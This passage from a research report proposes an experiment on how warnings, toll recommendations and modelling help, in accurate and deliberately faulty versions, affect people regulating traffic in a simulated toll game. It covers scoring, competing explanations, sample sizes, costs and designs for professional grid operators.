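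How long to wait depends on the agents. Simple cars react to a new toll at the next junction. The adaptive cars also had to learn new travel times, and they did so at very different speeds. If the travel time on a road changes once and then stays the same, a car that gives its old estimate a weight of 0.2 has 4% of its original error left after two trips on that road. A car with a weight of 0.8 still has about 11% left after ten trips. Waiting long enough for the slowest learners might leave time for very few toll changes in a 25-minute game.

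The limit will also sometimes block an urgently needed change. A city could make exceptions for emergencies, but officials under pressure may then treat ordinary jams as emergencies. Limits may also work badly alongside other aids. The 2017 warnings seemed to do harm in only one condition, which had a toll budget, so a city that wants both warnings and a limit should test them together.

### An experiment that could settle the question

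The experiment would reuse the toll game with the limited budget, because the warnings seemed to do harm there. Researchers would recruit everyone for the same study and assign them at random, which would remove the main weakness of the 2017 comparison. Each participant would get one of four levels of help, and each kind of aid would come in an accurate and a faulty version.

| Aid | Accurate version | Faulty version |
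|---|---|---|
| None | The map and toll controls only | Does not apply |
| Warnings | Roads turn red before a jam | The forecast ignores the latest toll changes |
| Recommendations | Tolls that a full simulation expects to raise throughput | Tolls based on the wrong favourite junction |
| Help with modelling | Practice on the real cars and a record of how they respond | Practice on cars that prefer a different junction |

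That makes seven groups, or 14 if each is run with both simple and adaptive cars. Good and bad advice are tested in separate groups, rather than mixed for each person, because a bad toll in minute 5 can still affect the traffic in minute 10. Separate groups make the effect of faulty advice on a whole game clear.

The simulation would also run without people. Some runs would have no regulation, with tolls left at 50 cents, and some would have well-chosen fixed tolls. Others would have an automated regulator that receives the same traffic information as the participants. A final set would use complete information about every car's preferences to estimate the best possible result. All groups would have the same random sequence of destinations, so that none benefits from easier traffic by chance.

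Researchers could then score each regulator by the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

share achieved = (throughput with the regulator − throughput with no regulation) / (best throughput − throughput with no regulation)

Suppose throughput is 60 with no regulation and 100 at best. An unaided person who reaches 84 achieves 60% of the possible improvement, a person with warnings who reaches 80 achieves 50%, and an automated regulator that reaches 92 achieves 80%. In this example, the person with warnings does worse than the unaided person but still better than no regulation. If unregulated adaptive cars already come close to the best result, small changes in throughput will change this score a lot, so the researchers should compare raw throughput as well. They should also report the cars' total utility, with tolls counted once as a loss and once as money the city can spend, because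 throughput doesn't measure whether cars reach their destinations.

Each person would play two games with the assigned aid, take a test of their mental model, and then play a final game without the aid. The test should go beyond naming the favourite junction. Participants could predict from paused maps how many cars will leave a road if its toll rises by 20 cents, and the simulation could supply the right answers. The group without an aid would play the same number of games, so that practice could not explain a difference between the groups in the final game.

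The main explanations for harmful warnings predict different results.

| Why warnings might do harm | Effect of accurate warnings | Mental-model test | Final game without warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People watch the colours instead of the cars | Lower throughput | Worse than unaided | Still worse |
| People react to too many warnings | Lower throughput | About the same | About the same |
| People act on wrong forecasts | Little or no harm | About the same | About the same |

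The second row is less certain than it looks, because people who change tolls constantly may also learn less. A log of every toll change would help distinguish it from the first row by showing whether people with warnings acted more often and whether they spent their budgets on roads that didn't need it.

The simulation also lets researchers replay decisions, which is impossible in a real city. Whenever a participant accepts a recommended toll, researchers can save the state of the traffic and later rerun the game from that moment with the old toll to see how the decision affected throughput. Experiments on AI-assisted judgement can count how often people follow bad advice, but this one could also measure how much each mistake harms everyone else.

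### How many people it needs

For a comparison between two groups, with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the size of the difference in standard deviations. For d = 0.5 this gives 63, and a small correction makes it 64. The table shows what different group sizes could detect.

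| People per group | What the experiment would detect 80% of the time | Total for 14 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A difference of about 1.2 standard deviations | 168 |
| 64 | A difference of 0.5 | 896 |
| 112 | A difference of 0.5, after correcting for 12 comparisons | 1,568 |
| 126 | A gap of 0.5 between an aid's effect with simple cars and its effect with adaptive cars | 1,764 |

The 12 comparisons in the third row are between each of the six aided groups and the unaided group, once for each type of car. The comparison in the last row needs the most people because it is between two differences, each with its own random error.

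With 64 people per group, researchers who found no difference could still rule out a large benefit or harm, because the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.35 standard deviations either way, compared with about 0.85 for groups of 12. In the mental-model test, groups of 64 would also usually be large enough to detect a fall from 75% to 50% in the share of people who name the right junction.

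Testing 896 people for an hour and a half each would take 1,344 hours and cost about $20,000 at $15 an hour. A cheaper first study would use only simple cars and accurate aids, which needs four groups and 256 people. It would show whether the harm from warnings is real and whether help with modelling avoids it. The researchers could add adaptive cars and faulty advice afterwards.

Experiments with professionals need a different design because there are so few of them. If TenneT divided its eight senior operators into two groups of four, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 2.4 standard deviations or more. Each operator could instead handle many simulated days, some with the tool and some without, in random order. AI4REALNET has simulators for power grids, railways and air traffic that could supply the days and record overloads and delays. However, operators would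 carry what they learned on aided days into unaided ones, so this design could show whether a tool helps while people have it, but would not clearly show how losing it affects their skills.
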